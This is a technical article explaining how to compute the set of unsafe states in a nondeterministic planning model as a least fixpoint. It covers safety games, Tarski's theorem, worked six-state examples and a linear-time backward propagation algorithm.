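# Computing the set of unsafe states as a least fixpoint

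## States, actions and what makes a state unsafe

In automated planning, program verification and reinforcement learning (the training of an agent by trial, error and reward), a state is unsafe if an agent in it can no longer guarantee that it will avoid failure, even if the failure has not happened yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, because past a certain point braking cannot stop it in time. Every state between that point and the edge is unsafe, even though the car is still driving normally.

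Given a finite model of the environment and a list of the failures, a computer can find the exact set of unsafe states. This set is a least fixpoint, the smallest set that satisfies a condition referring to the set itself. The usual way to compute it is to work backwards from the failures. A component called a shield can then restrict a running agent by blocking every action that might lead into the set.

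### The model

The model has a finite number of states, n. A state describes only what matters for safety, and the agent always knows which state it is in. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a drone delivering a package in a city, where a state is the grid cell in which the drone is flying. The state omits the temperature and the delivery address because they don't affect collisions.

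In each state the agent has one or more actions to choose from. An action a in state s has a set of outcomes, T(s,a), which are the states that may follow. If the drone heads north in a southwest wind, it may arrive in the cell to the north or the one to the northeast, so this action has two outcomes.

Three numbers describe the size of a model: n is the number of states, m is the number of state-action pairs, and b is the largest number of outcomes that any pair has. A state-action pair is a state together with one action available in it. Every state has at least one action, so m is at least n. A transition is a pair together with one of its outcomes, so there are at most b times m transitions.

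Many real tasks end, leaving the system in a terminal state with no natural next action. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) gives each terminal state an action that leads back to the same state. A system that has finished its task successfully then stays in that state forever, and every run can be treated as infinite.

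A fail state is a state that is itself the bad event, such as the drone being inside a building. Somebody has to specify the set of fail states, F, in advance as an input to the problem. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. It fixes the agent's choices but not their outcomes, so one policy usually allows many different runs from the same starting state.

A state s is **unsafe** if, under every policy, at least one possible run from s contains a fail state. U is the set of all unsafe states. It includes F, the set of fail states, because a run that starts in a fail state has already failed. For any state outside U, there is a policy under which no run ever fails. A **forbidden action** in a given state is one with at least one outcome in U.

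These policies look only at the current state, but an agent with memory can do no better. *Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs* (2022) treats this as an easy case of a more general theorem. To stay safe, the agent only has to keep choosing moves that remain among the safe states, and those moves do not depend on how it reached its current state. Choosing actions at random does not help either, because every action that might be selected must itself be safe, so the agent can pick one of them and always use it.

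### An example with six states

The following system is small enough to work through by hand.

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fail state) | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 or 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 or 0 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

There are 6 states, 10 state-action pairs and 12 transitions. No pair has more than two outcomes, so the number b is 2. (The letter also names an action in the table. As a number it matters only for the cost of algorithms.)

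In state 4, action a leads directly to the fail state, and action b may do so. Under any policy, a run from state 4 can fail at the next step, so the state is unsafe.

In state 3, action b may lead directly to 0, and action a always leads to 4, where the agent can no longer guarantee that it will avoid failure. State 3 is therefore also unsafe, even though an agent there can avoid failing at the next step by choosing a.

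States 1 and 2 are safe, even though action b leads from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, which are both unsafe. Action a leads from each to the other, so an agent that always chooses a alternates between them for ever and never reaches a fail state. This reasoning is circular, since state 1 is safe because 2 is and 2 is safe because 1 is. The circularity is harmless here because safety permits a run that goes on for ever without reaching a fail state. State 5 is safe for the same reason, since it leads only back to itself.

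So U = {0, 3, 4}. Seven of the ten state-action pairs are forbidden: a in state 0, b in states 1 and 2, and both actions in states 3 and 4. The other three pairs are a in states 1, 2 and 5.

An agent in an unsafe state has no guarantee of avoiding failure, though it may still avoid it. For example, an agent in state 4 that tries action b may land in state 5 and be permanently out of danger. Failure also need not follow soon after a forbidden action. The only outcome of b in state 1 is state 3, which is not a fail state, and from there the agent can delay failure for at least one more step.

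A forbidden action is not necessarily a mistake. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) look for the decisions that cause a learned policy to fail. They define a *fault* as an action that the policy takes in a safe state and that has an unsafe state among its outcomes. Suppose a policy chooses a in state 1 and b in state 2. From either state, it can end in a failure that a better policy would have avoided. Only the choice of b in state 2 is a fault, because a leads from state 1 to state 2, which is still safe. Of the seven forbidden actions in the six-state system, only b in state 1 and b in state 2 could be faults. The other five are in states that are already unsafe.

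### Why probabilities play no part

The table lists the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Even if action b in state 4 led to failure once in a million tries and to state 5 otherwise, state 4 would still be unsafe and b would still be forbidden there. This is known as the "sure" reading of a requirement. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as ignoring the probabilities and treating the environment as an adversary.

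For safety, requiring the agent to avoid failure with probability 1 is equivalent to requiring that no possible run fails, as *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) explains. A run that fails does so after finitely many steps. The probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. A policy that allows even one failing run therefore fails with positive probability.

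For goals that the agent has to reach, the two readings can give different answers. Chatterjee's group illustrates this with a pack of cards that has one missing. A player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as she likes, and then has to name the missing card. If she waits until she has seen all 51 others, she wins with probability 1. But one of those cards might never turn up, in which case she never guesses. Such a run has probability 0 only because it is infinitely long, whereas a violation of safety always occurs after finitely many steps.

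Chatterjee and colleagues also recall a standard result about Markov decision processes, which add probabilities to models of this kind. The result is that if policies can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1, then some policy reaches exactly 1. For safety, this means that each unsafe state in a finite model has a positive minimum risk across all policies. The size of that risk depends on the probabilities, but whether it is above zero depends only on which outcomes are possible.

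This makes the model easier to build, since nobody has to estimate how often the wind blows the drone off course. But the list of outcomes must be complete. If somebody overlooks that b in state 4 can lead to 0, then b appears to lead only to 5, and state 4 looks safe when it is unsafe. State 3, which is also unsafe, then looks safe too, because action a takes the agent from there to 4. Listing an outcome that can never occur may add states to U but cannot remove any.

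Könighofer and colleagues note that the worst-case view does not distinguish between improbable and likely events and may be overly conservative. A drone can perhaps never rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves very irregularly, so under this view it would never be safe in the air. In the view's favour, they mention that there may not be enough data to derive probabilities. People also want an absolute guarantee for some systems.

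One can picture the worst case as a *safety game*. The agent picks an action, an imaginary opponent picks one of that action's outcomes, and the opponent wins if play ever reaches a fail state. In the example, an opponent who picks 0 whenever the agent tries b in state 3 or 4 wins from either state within two steps, whatever the agent does.

The game matches the definition of U, but this needs proof because the definition allows a different failing run for each policy, whereas the opponent needs a single strategy that beats every policy. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves, for finite graphs, the classical theorem that one of the two players has a winning strategy from every position. Therefore, if no policy can guarantee safety, the opponent can force a failure.

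Planning researchers often assume fairness, meaning that an action repeated infinitely often must eventually produce each of its outcomes. Schmalz and Jain point out that this assumption is compatible with an opponent who always picks the worst outcome, because the opponent is trying to reach a fail state in finitely many steps and never needs to trap the agent in an endless cycle.

### Safety properties

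Avoiding a set of fail states is the simplest case of a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. The term goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which distinguished safety properties from liveness properties, requirements that something must happen. For example, never putting a message into a full buffer is a safety property of a program, while eventually terminating is a liveness property.

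*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a requirement as a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment. Avoiding F is a safety property because nothing that follows a visit to a fail state can undo it. For the same reason, U does not depend on where state 0 leads. It would be the same set if the action in state 0 led to 5 instead of back to 0.

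An agent can satisfy a safety property without achieving anything. The agent that shuttles between states 1 and 2 forever is safe but may be useless, and so is a drone that never takes off, provided nothing can hit it on the ground. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on the runs of a system is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property, so the unsafe states cover only the safety part of what a designer usually wants. "The drone must reach its target" is a liveness property, but adding "within 30 minutes" makes it a safety property, because a violation then shows at a definite moment.

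Some safety properties depend on the system's history as well as its current state. Alshiekh and colleagues give two example rules for a water tank and its valve. The first is that the level must never fall below one litre, so every state with less than one litre is a fail state. The second is that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. A list of bad states can express this rule only if the state also records how long the valve has been open. The six-state system has a rule of the first kind, with F fixed from the start.

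### Differences in wording

Authors in this field define the same terms differently, and the meaning of "unsafe" varies most. Könighofer and colleagues reserve it for the fail states. In their survey, state 0 of the example would be unsafe, while 3 and 4 would be "dangerous". Alshiekh and colleagues also use "unsafe" only for the failures themselves, and in their safety games every other state counts as safe, including 3 and 4. They call the states from which the agent can guarantee safety the winning region. Their letter F stands for the set of safe states, not the fail states.

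Jain and colleagues use "unsafe" in both senses within one paper: for a state where the failure condition holds, and for a state from which no safe policy exists. Schmalz and Jain later gave the two senses separate names. The text above follows their usage: state 0 is a fail state, and states 0, 3 and 4 are all unsafe.

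## The recursive definition and why its smallest solution is the right one

The definition of an unsafe state refers to every policy and every run, and runs are infinitely long, so a computer cannot apply it directly. An equivalent rule requires checking only one step ahead. A state is unsafe if it is a fail state or if all its actions are forbidden, and an action is forbidden if at least one of its outcomes is unsafe. The rule is recursive because it defines "unsafe" in terms of itself.

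A rule without the recursion would be too weak. In *Controller Synthesis for Timed Automata*, Asarin, Maler and colleagues consider a controller that has to keep a system inside a set of good states. The straightforward solution would be to remove every action that might lead directly out of that set, but they point out that this can leave the controller in a state with no actions. In the six-state system, this rule would remove both actions in state 4, since each may lead to the fail state. It would keep action a in state 3, which leads to state 4, where the agent would be stuck. So the agent also has to avoid state 4, which rules out the last action in state 3, and so on until nothing changes.

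### The rule as an equation

Let X be any set of states, which serves as a guess at the set of unsafe states, and let A(s) be the set of actions available in state s. An operator, Φ, turns the guess into a new set:

Φ(X) = F ∪ {s : every a in A(s) has an outcome in X}

For a guess X at the set U of unsafe states, Φ(X) consists of the fail states and every state in which each action might lead into X. If the guess is right, Φ(X) = X. A set with this property is called a fixpoint of Φ, so the recursive rule is equivalent to requiring that U be a fixpoint.

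The guess {0, 3}, for example, is not a fixpoint. State 4 is the only state other than 0 in which every action might lead into {0, 3}, so Φ({0, 3}) = {0, 4}. The operator drops state 3 because action a leads from there to 4, which is safe under this guess.

The formula relies on every state having at least one action. In a state without actions, the condition "every action has an outcome in X" would hold trivially, so Φ would count the state as unsafe even if the system had stopped there because its task was finished. Schmalz and Jain avoid this by giving each terminal state an action that leads back to itself. Bojańczyk uses the same effect in his lecture notes on safety games, where a player who cannot move loses. The agent therefore fails by getting stuck, and he needs no separate set of fail states.

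### Four solutions

The equation Φ(X) = X does not determine which states are unsafe. In the six-state system, every fixpoint contains the fail state 0, and therefore also states 4 and 3, for the same reasons that those two states are unsafe.

The equation does not determine whether the remaining three states belong to X. The only action in state 5 leads back to 5, so 5 belongs to X if and only if 5 belongs to X, which is true either way. In state 1, action b leads to 3, which is already in X, so 1 belongs to X exactly if 2 does. In state 2, action b leads to 4, so 2 belongs to X exactly if 1 does. States 1 and 2 are therefore either both in X or both out, and 5 can be in or out independently of them, which gives four fixpoints.

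| Fixpoint of Φ | States that it treats as safe |
|---|---|
| {0, 3, 4} | 1, 2, 5 |
| {0, 3, 4, 5} | 1, 2 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} | 5 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | none |

The three larger fixpoints classify harmless loops as unsafe. If state 5 stands for a finished task, two of them classify success as unsafe. In {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, state 1 is unsafe because 2 is, and 2 is unsafe because 1 is. Each of these two states has another action that leads towards failure, but the agent does not have to take it. The reasoning that makes the remaining actions unsafe is circular and never reaches a fail state.

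The equation has more than one solution in every system that has any safe states. The set of all states is always a solution, since every action has some outcome and that outcome is in the set. It is the only solution if every state is unsafe.

The right choice of fixpoint depends on how one judges an infinite play. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) compares safety objectives with reachability objectives, under which a player has to reach some target, and notes that the difference matters only where infinite plays are possible. An agent that alternates forever between states 1 and 2 satisfies the safety objective, because it never fails. If the agent instead had to reach state 5 in finitely many steps, the same play would be a loss, and the fixpoint {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} would be exactly the set of states from which the agent cannot guarantee success.

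### Monotonicity and the Knaster–Tarski theorem

We can pick the smallest fixpoint only if one fixpoint is contained in all the others. Some collections of sets have no such member. For example, neither {1} nor {2} contains the other. Φ has a smallest fixpoint because it is monotone, which means that adding elements to its input never removes elements from its output. Formally, X ⊆ Y implies Φ(X) ⊆ Φ(Y).

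Φ is monotone, meaning that if Y contains X, then Φ(Y) contains Φ(X). Any fail state in Φ(X) is also in Φ(Y). For any other state in Φ(X), every action has an outcome in X, and therefore in Y, so the state is also in Φ(Y). Adding states to the list of unsafe ones may therefore make further states unsafe but cannot make any state safe.

Recursive rules without this property may have no solution. For example, no set X satisfies the rule that a state belongs to X exactly if one of its actions has all its outcomes outside X. State 5's only action leads back to 5, so the rule puts 5 in X exactly if 5 is not in X.

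Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proves that the fixpoints of a monotone operator on a complete lattice themselves form a complete lattice, so there is always a least fixpoint and a greatest one. He and Knaster had proved a version for sets in 1927, and he found the general form in 1939. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which any group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The subsets of a set of states form one, with unions as the least upper bounds and intersections as the greatest lower bounds. The four fixpoints of the example form a diamond, with {0, 3, 4} at the bottom, all six states at the top and the other two side by side between them.

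The proof for the least fixpoint of Φ is short. Let L be the intersection of all sets X with Φ(X) ⊆ X, the sets to which Φ adds nothing new. There is at least one such set, the set of all states.

1. L is contained in each such X, so by monotonicity Φ(L) ⊆ Φ(X) ⊆ X. Since Φ(L) lies inside every one of these sets, it lies inside their intersection, so Φ(L) ⊆ L.
2. Applying Φ to both sides gives Φ(Φ(L)) ⊆ Φ(L). So Φ(L) is itself one of the sets in the collection, and L, as the intersection, lies inside it: L ⊆ Φ(L).
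3. The two inclusions together give Φ(L) = L. Every other fixpoint also belongs to the collection and therefore contains L.

Tarski argues the other way up. He constructs the greatest fixpoint first, and obtains the least by reversing the order of the lattice.

### Building the least fixpoint from the empty set

The proof describes L as an intersection, but computing L that way would mean checking every subset X of the states to see whether Φ(X) ⊆ X. The six states in the example have 64 subsets, and only the four fixpoints satisfy this condition. With 50 states, there would be more than a quadrillion subsets. It is much easier to start from the empty set and apply Φ repeatedly.

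| Step | Result | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(∅) | {0} | 0 is a fail state |
| Φ({0}) | {0, 4} | in 4, both actions may lead to 0 |
| Φ({0, 4}) | {0, 3, 4} | in 3, action a leads to 4 and action b may lead to 0 |
| Φ({0, 3, 4}) | {0, 3, 4} | nothing |

The sets in this sequence can only grow. The empty set is contained in Φ(∅), and applying Φ repeatedly to both sides shows that each set is contained in the next. In a model with n states, the growth stops after at most n steps, and the set at which it stops is a fixpoint. This is the least fixpoint. Any fixpoint X contains the empty set, so Φ(∅) ⊆ Φ(X) = X. By the same argument, X contains every later set in the sequence.

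*NP Reasoning in the Monotone μ-Calculus* (2020) gives this result in general form. For a monotone operator on the subsets of a set with n elements, applying the operator n times produces the least fixpoint when starting from the empty set and the greatest when starting from the full set. Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, prove the whole of Tarski's theorem by iteration, using sequences that may continue beyond infinitely many steps, which a finite model never needs. An efficient program avoids re-examining every state at every step.

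Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016) recall in *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* that the iteration can start from any set contained in the least fixpoint, not just the empty set. A program may therefore start from F, or from an incomplete list of states already known to be unsafe.

If the starting list includes a safe state, the iteration can end at the wrong set or never end. If the list is {0, 5}, the iteration ends at {0, 3, 4, 5}, because state 5's only action leads back to 5 and so 5 never leaves the list. If the list is {0, 1, 3, 4}, the iteration alternates forever between {0, 2, 3, 4} and {0, 1, 3, 4}. Φ first adds state 2 because 1 is on the list, and removes 1 because 2 is not. The next step reverses both changes.

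The **rank** of an unsafe state is the round in which it enters the set, counting the round that adds the fail states as round 0. In the example, state 0 has rank 0, state 4 has rank 1 and state 3 has rank 2. States 1, 2 and 5 never enter the set, so they have no finite rank.

### Why the least fixpoint is the set of unsafe states

The least fixpoint L is defined by a rule about single steps, whereas the original definition of U concerns policies and infinite runs. The two sets are equal if every state in L is unsafe in the original sense and every state outside L is safe.

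If a state s in L has rank k, an opponent who picks the outcomes can force a failure within k steps. If k is 0, the failure has already happened. If k is greater than 0, s entered the set in round k because each of its actions has an outcome that entered earlier, so whichever action the agent takes, the opponent can pick an outcome of lower rank. The rank is a whole number that falls at every step, so it reaches 0 after at most k steps. *Games on Graphs* bases its proof on the same descending sequence of ranks.

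This works whichever actions the agent chooses, so under every policy some run fails, which is the original definition of an unsafe state.

Now take a state s outside L. Since L = Φ(L), s is also outside Φ(L), so by the definition of Φ it is not a fail state and has at least one action with no outcome in L. If the agent chooses such an action, it arrives at a state outside L, which also has such an action. By induction, an agent that always chooses such actions never enters L, and so never reaches a fail state, because L contains all of F. So s is safe, which proves that L = U. The agent needs no memory for this, and if a state has several such actions, it may choose a different one on each visit.

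The second half of the proof uses only the fact that L is a fixpoint, so it applies to the larger fixpoints too. An agent that starts in state 1 and treats {0, 3, 4, 5} as unsafe will never fail, but it avoids state 5 unnecessarily. If it treats all six states as unsafe, it has no safe state to start in. The first half of the proof relies on ranks, which exist only for states reached by the iteration from the empty set. A larger fixpoint therefore still guarantees safety but restricts the agent more than necessary, while the smallest one excludes only the states it must to give that guarantee.

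A set that is too small is dangerous. If the iteration stops early, at {0, 4}, every state in the set is unsafe, but state 3 is missing. Action b in state 1 then looks harmless, although it leads to state 3, from which the agent cannot guarantee safety.

The opponent has a harder task than the agent, because it must keep the run inside U and also make progress towards a fail state. Suppose a state has a single action, which leads either back to the same state or to a fail state. The state is unsafe, but an opponent who always returns to it stays inside U without ever causing a failure. The opponent avoids this by always choosing an outcome of lower rank.

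Rank also measures how long the agent can delay failure. If a state has rank k, with k at least 1, then at least one of its actions has no outcome of rank below k − 1, since otherwise the state would have entered the set earlier. Always choosing such an action guarantees that no failure happens before step k. In state 3 this is action a, which delays failure until at least the second step. Action b may lead to failure at once, but it may also lead to state 2, which is safe. Rank describes only the worst case, so an agent that knows something about the probabilities may have good reason to take b.

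### The safe states as a greatest fixpoint

The same computation can run on the safe states instead. Let Y be a guess at the set of safe states. The complementary operator is

Ψ(Y) = {s not in F : some a in A(s) has all its outcomes in Y}

A state is outside Φ(X) exactly if it is not a fail state and some action has all its outcomes outside X. So the complement of Φ(X) is Ψ applied to the complement of X, and X is a fixpoint of Φ exactly if its complement is a fixpoint of Ψ. Since a larger set has a smaller complement, the complement of the least fixpoint of Φ is the greatest fixpoint of Ψ, which is the set of safe states.

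To find the set of safe states, one starts with all the states and removes some in each round. In the example, the first round removes 0, the second removes 4 and the third removes 3, which leaves {1, 2, 5}. States are removed in the order they enter the unsafe set.

Asarin and colleagues run their algorithm in this direction and remove actions as well as states. If the algorithm removes an action in round i, the environment can drive the system out of the good set within i steps of the agent choosing that action. In the six-state system, the algorithm removes action b from state 1 in round 3, and the environment can force the run through states 3 and 4 to state 0 in three steps.

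Tarski's theorem also gives the greatest fixpoint of Ψ as the union of all sets Y with Y ⊆ Ψ(Y). Such a set contains no fail states, and each of its states has an action that is certain to lead to a state in the set. A state is safe exactly if it belongs to at least one such set. In the example, {1, 2} and {5} are such sets. The set {1, 2} is therefore a proof that state 1 is safe, and checking it only requires looking at action a in each of the two states.

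Showing that a state is unsafe therefore takes a finite chain of reasons that ends at a fail state, and every state without such a chain counts as safe. If we instead required a finite chain of reasons to call a state safe, no state would qualify. The *least* fixpoint of Ψ is always empty, because no action has all its outcomes in the empty set.

### Safety games

Computer scientists often draw the problem as a graph in which each position belongs to one of the two players. States belong to the agent, who moves by choosing an action, and state-action pairs belong to the opponent, who moves by choosing an outcome. The graph of the six-state system has 16 positions, one for each of its 6 states and 10 state-action pairs.

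The backward computation then alternates between two tests. An opponent's position joins the set if at least one of its moves leads into the set, and an agent's position joins if all its moves do. Each application of Φ performs both tests, so a state of rank k enters in round 2k of the game version. The finished set is the *attractor* of the fail states, the set of positions from which the opponent can force a visit to a fail state. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) recalls the standard result that the opponent can force such a visit within i moves from any position found by round i.

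In the example, the attractor contains 10 of the 16 positions: the three unsafe states and the seven forbidden state-action pairs. The other six are states 1, 2 and 5 and the three pairs that combine each of these states with its action a. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls such a remainder a closed set, meaning that the opponent has no move from it into the attractor and the agent always has a move that stays outside the attractor.

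### How the order of moves changes the operator

In the model so far, the agent commits to an action before the opponent picks an outcome, just as a drone pilot chooses a heading without knowing the next gust of wind. In digital circuit design, the order is often reversed. Brenguier and colleagues study circuits that receive an input from their environment at each step and contain an error bit, which a controller must keep at 0. The controller receives the current input before it responds.

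Suppose that the next state, δ(s,i,a), depends on the present state s, the environment's input i and the agent's action a, with nothing left to chance. An agent that moves first faces the outcomes T(s,a), which are the states δ(s,i,a) for all possible inputs i. The two orders then lead to different conditions for adding a state to Φ(X):

| Who moves first | Condition for adding s |
|---|---|
| the agent | for every action a there is an input i with δ(s,i,a) in X |
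| the environment | there is an input i such that δ(s,i,a) is in X for every action a |

If the agent moves first, a state is unsafe when every action has some input, possibly a different one for each action, that leads to an unsafe state. If the environment moves first, a single input has to lead to an unsafe state whatever the agent's reply. *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs* (2013) uses the second convention and writes the one-step tests for the two players as formulas that differ in their quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists").

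A coin game shows how much this matters. In each round, the opponent lays down a coin, and the agent has to name the side facing up. The game has two states, "playing" and "failed". A right answer leads to another round in "playing", and a wrong one moves the game to "failed".

If the agent has to answer before the opponent lays the coin, each answer has an input that makes it wrong. The iteration starts with {failed} and adds "playing" in the next round, so both states are unsafe. If the agent sees the coin first, it can avoid failure by naming the side that is showing. No input defeats both replies, so the iteration stops at {failed} and "playing" is safe. The available answers and the rule for which ones fail are the same in both versions.

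Ehlers (2011), in *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis*, describes the same situation using a circuit in which one output must equal one input at every step. A Mealy machine can meet this requirement because its output may depend on the current input, but a Moore machine cannot, because its output depends only on its current state and is therefore set before the input arrives. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023) shows with a similar example that a Moore machine succeeds if the output only has to copy the *previous* input. In the coin game, the agent would likewise be able to name the previous round's coin if the state records it.

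Seeing the input first never hurts the agent. If one input defeats every reply, then every reply has an input that defeats it, so the condition with the environment first is stricter. Starting from the same fail states, it adds only states that the other condition also adds, so its least fixpoint is contained in the other condition's. The TLSF document gives the corresponding rule for circuits, which is that a Mealy machine can achieve whatever a Moore machine can, but not the reverse.

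If both sides move simultaneously, an agent that needs a guarantee is no better off than if it moved first. Asarin and colleagues define their game with simultaneous moves, but keep an action only if it works against every move the environment might make. In a simultaneous coin game, the agent could survive each round with probability one half by choosing at random, but it would still have no guarantee of surviving.

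Software for synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from requirements, has used both conventions. Of the four publicly available tools Ehlers surveyed that start from requirements in temporal logic, Anzu lets the controller see the input first and Acacia does not, so the same requirement can be achievable in one tool and impossible in the other. To show that no controller exists, Acacia looks for a winning strategy for the environment. It negates the requirement, swaps inputs and outputs, and switches conventions, because swapping the players changes which one moves first. A program can support both orders with little extra work. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) represents the game as a decision diagram, placing the input variables before the output variables for Mealy machines and after them for Moore machines.

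Making the input part of the state also lets us keep the original Φ when the agent moves second. The coin game then has three states: "heads showing", "tails showing" and "failed". In "heads showing", the action "heads" leads to one of the first two states, depending on how the opponent lays the next coin, and the action "tails" leads to "failed". Under Φ, only "failed" is then unsafe, which is correct. This encoding can require up to one copy of every state for each possible input.

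The order of moves therefore depends on what the agent knows when it acts. If the model's states include information that the real agent receives only after acting, the computed set of unsafe states may be too small. If they omit information that the agent has when it acts, the set may be too large but not too small.

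## The backward propagation algorithm and its cost

Applying Φ repeatedly finds the set of unsafe states, but it repeats most of its work. In the six-state system, a program that works this way goes through all 12 transitions in every round, even though each round adds at most one state. A better method works backwards from each newly found unsafe state and follows no transition more than once.

### Repeated evaluation

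The simple program marks the fail states and then applies Φ in rounds. In each round it goes through the outcomes of every state-action pair, and it stops when a round adds no new marks.

Each round examines at most bm transitions. Fijalkow and Horn note in *Regular Games* that at most n − 1 rounds can change anything once the fail states are marked. A final round confirms that nothing changes, so the program examines at most nbm transitions. This is usually written O(nbm), where the O means that constant factors are ignored.

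For the six-state system, the program needs three rounds, including the final one, and examines 36 transitions.

Lecture notes from TU Braunschweig give a higher estimate for this method, the square of the number of positions multiplied by the number of moves. One factor of the number of positions is unnecessary, because the algorithm needs to check each move only once per round.

Planning researchers know the same procedure as value iteration. Schmalz and Jain write V(s) = 1 for a marked state and V(s) = 0 for any other, and update every state that is not a fail state by the rule

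V(s) ← min over actions a of (max over outcomes t in T(s,a) of V(t))

The maximum is 1 if at least one of an action's outcomes is marked. The minimum is 1 only if every action has a marked outcome. The rule is therefore Φ in different notation.

### Counting the actions that remain

The faster method needs two data structures. The first stores the transitions in reverse, with a list for each state t of the state-action pairs that have t as an outcome. The second is a counter for each state of its actions that are not yet forbidden.

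When the program finds that t is unsafe, only the actions in t's list are affected. It forbids each one that isn't already forbidden and lowers the counter of that action's state by one. If a counter reaches zero, every action in that state is forbidden, so the state is unsafe. The program then adds the state to a worklist of unsafe states whose predecessors it still has to check.

```
for each state s:
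    unsafe[s] = false
    counter[s] = number of actions in s
    into[s] = empty list

for each state s and action a in s:
    forbidden[s,a] = false
    for each outcome t in T(s,a):
        add (s,a) to into[t]

worklist = empty queue
for each fail state s:
    unsafe[s] = true
    add s to worklist

while worklist is not empty:
    remove the first state t from worklist
    for each (s,a) in into[t]:
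        if not forbidden[s,a]:
            forbidden[s,a] = true
            counter[s] = counter[s] - 1
            if counter[s] = 0 and not unsafe[s]:
                unsafe[s] = true
                add s to worklist
```

In the six-state system, the counters start at 1 for states 0 and 5 and at 2 for the other four. The worklist contains only state 0.

| State removed | Pairs that lead to it | Counters | Added to worklist |
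|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a in 0, b in 3, a in 4, b in 4 | state 0: 1 to 0; state 3: 2 to 1; state 4: 2 to 0 | 4 |
| 4 | b in 2, a in 3 | state 2: 2 to 1; state 3: 1 to 0 | 3 |
| 3 | b in 1 | state 1: 2 to 1 | nothing |

The worklist is now empty, and states 0, 3 and 4 are marked. The counter of state 0 also reached zero, but the program did not add the state again because it was already marked.

The main loop inspected 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 of the 12 transitions. The other five lead to states 1, 2 and 5, which never entered the worklist. The program had already read all 12 once to build the reverse lists. At the end, the counters of states 1, 2 and 5 were each 1, the number of actions an agent may still take in that state.

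The program can take states from the worklist in any order without changing the final set. If the worklist is a queue, states come out in order of rank, so the program can also record ranks. It gives each new state a rank one higher than that of the state whose removal brought the new state's counter to zero. If the worklist is a stack, the program may reach a state by a long route before it tries a shorter one, and so record too high a rank.

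The program can also store, with each forbidden action, the outcome t that led the program to forbid it. This adapts a suggestion in the TU Braunschweig notes to record the move that caused a position to enter the set. For state 3, the program would store state 4 with action a and state 0 with action b. Following these records from any unsafe state gives the opponent's strategy for forcing a failure.

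### A chain of 1,000 states

The difference between the two methods is greatest in a long chain. Suppose states 0 to 999 have one action each. State 0 is the only fail state and leads back to itself, while every other state n leads to state n − 1. All 1,000 states are unsafe, and state 999 has rank 999.

Repeated evaluation adds one new state per round, so it takes 999 rounds to add the states and one more to confirm the result. Each round checks all 1,000 transitions, for a total of one million transition checks. The worklist method follows each of the 1,000 transitions once.

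Repeated evaluation takes less work if the program skips states that already have a mark. It then examines 499,500 transitions, about half as many. If it also uses new marks immediately instead of waiting for the next round, the order of the states matters. It finishes the chain in one pass if it goes up from state 1 to state 999, but still finds only one state per pass if it goes down. In a model with many branches and loops, a good order is rarely obvious in advance.

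The gap is much smaller when every unsafe state is within a few steps of failure. For example, if no unsafe state has a rank above 1, repeated evaluation needs at most two rounds.

*Games on Graphs* describes a method between the two. It uses the reversed graph to find the positions with a move into the current set, so it does not have to search the whole graph for candidates. It then checks in the original graph whether all of a candidate's moves lead into the set. Keeping a count of each position's moves not yet found to lead into the set would make this check unnecessary. The saving from using the reversed graph shrinks as the graph becomes denser, and disappears if every position has a move to every other.

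### Prop-U and its bounds

Schmalz and Jain call their version of the backward method Prop-U, for "propagate unsafe states". They adapted it from Diekert and Kufleitner's algorithm for reachability games, and they describe it as folklore that a linear-time method for such games exists. Prop-U stores a value V(s) for each state and a value Q(s,a) for each state-action pair. All values start at 0 except those of the fail states, which start at 1. A 1 means that the program has proved the state unsafe or the action forbidden, and a 0 means only that it hasn't yet done so.

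The proof that Prop-U is correct has the same two halves as the one for the least fixpoint. Only unsafe states enter the worklist, because any state other than a fail state has to wait until each of its actions has an outcome that entered earlier. (The proof in the technical report states at this point that all the successors are unsafe. The algorithm requires only one unsafe outcome per action, and that is enough.)

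Prop-U also finds every unsafe state. A state that never enters the worklist keeps an action with Q(s,a) = 0, and an agent that always chooses such actions never reaches a fail state.

Let p be the number of forbidden state-action pairs. Schmalz and Jain prove that the running time of Prop-U is at least proportional to p and at most proportional to bp. The program processes each unsafe state once, so it visits a forbidden pair once for each of the pair's unsafe outcomes, which is between 1 and b times. In the six-state system, p is 7 and b is 2, so the program must make between 7 and 14 visits. It makes 7 because no action there has two unsafe outcomes.

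The worst-case running time is Θ(bm). This happens, for example, if all states are unsafe and every action has b outcomes, since the program then follows every transition in the model. If the starting state is safe, the best-case running time is Θ(|F|), where |F| is the number of fail states. This happens if no other state leads to a fail state, so the program only has to go through F. If the starting state is unsafe, the program can stop as soon as it discovers this.

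Schmalz and Jain think it unlikely that any algorithm has a better worst case than Θ(bm). A simple argument supports them when the model is given as a list of outcomes for each action. Suppose every state has a single action and no outcome is a fail state. A program then has to read every outcome to rule out a fail state.

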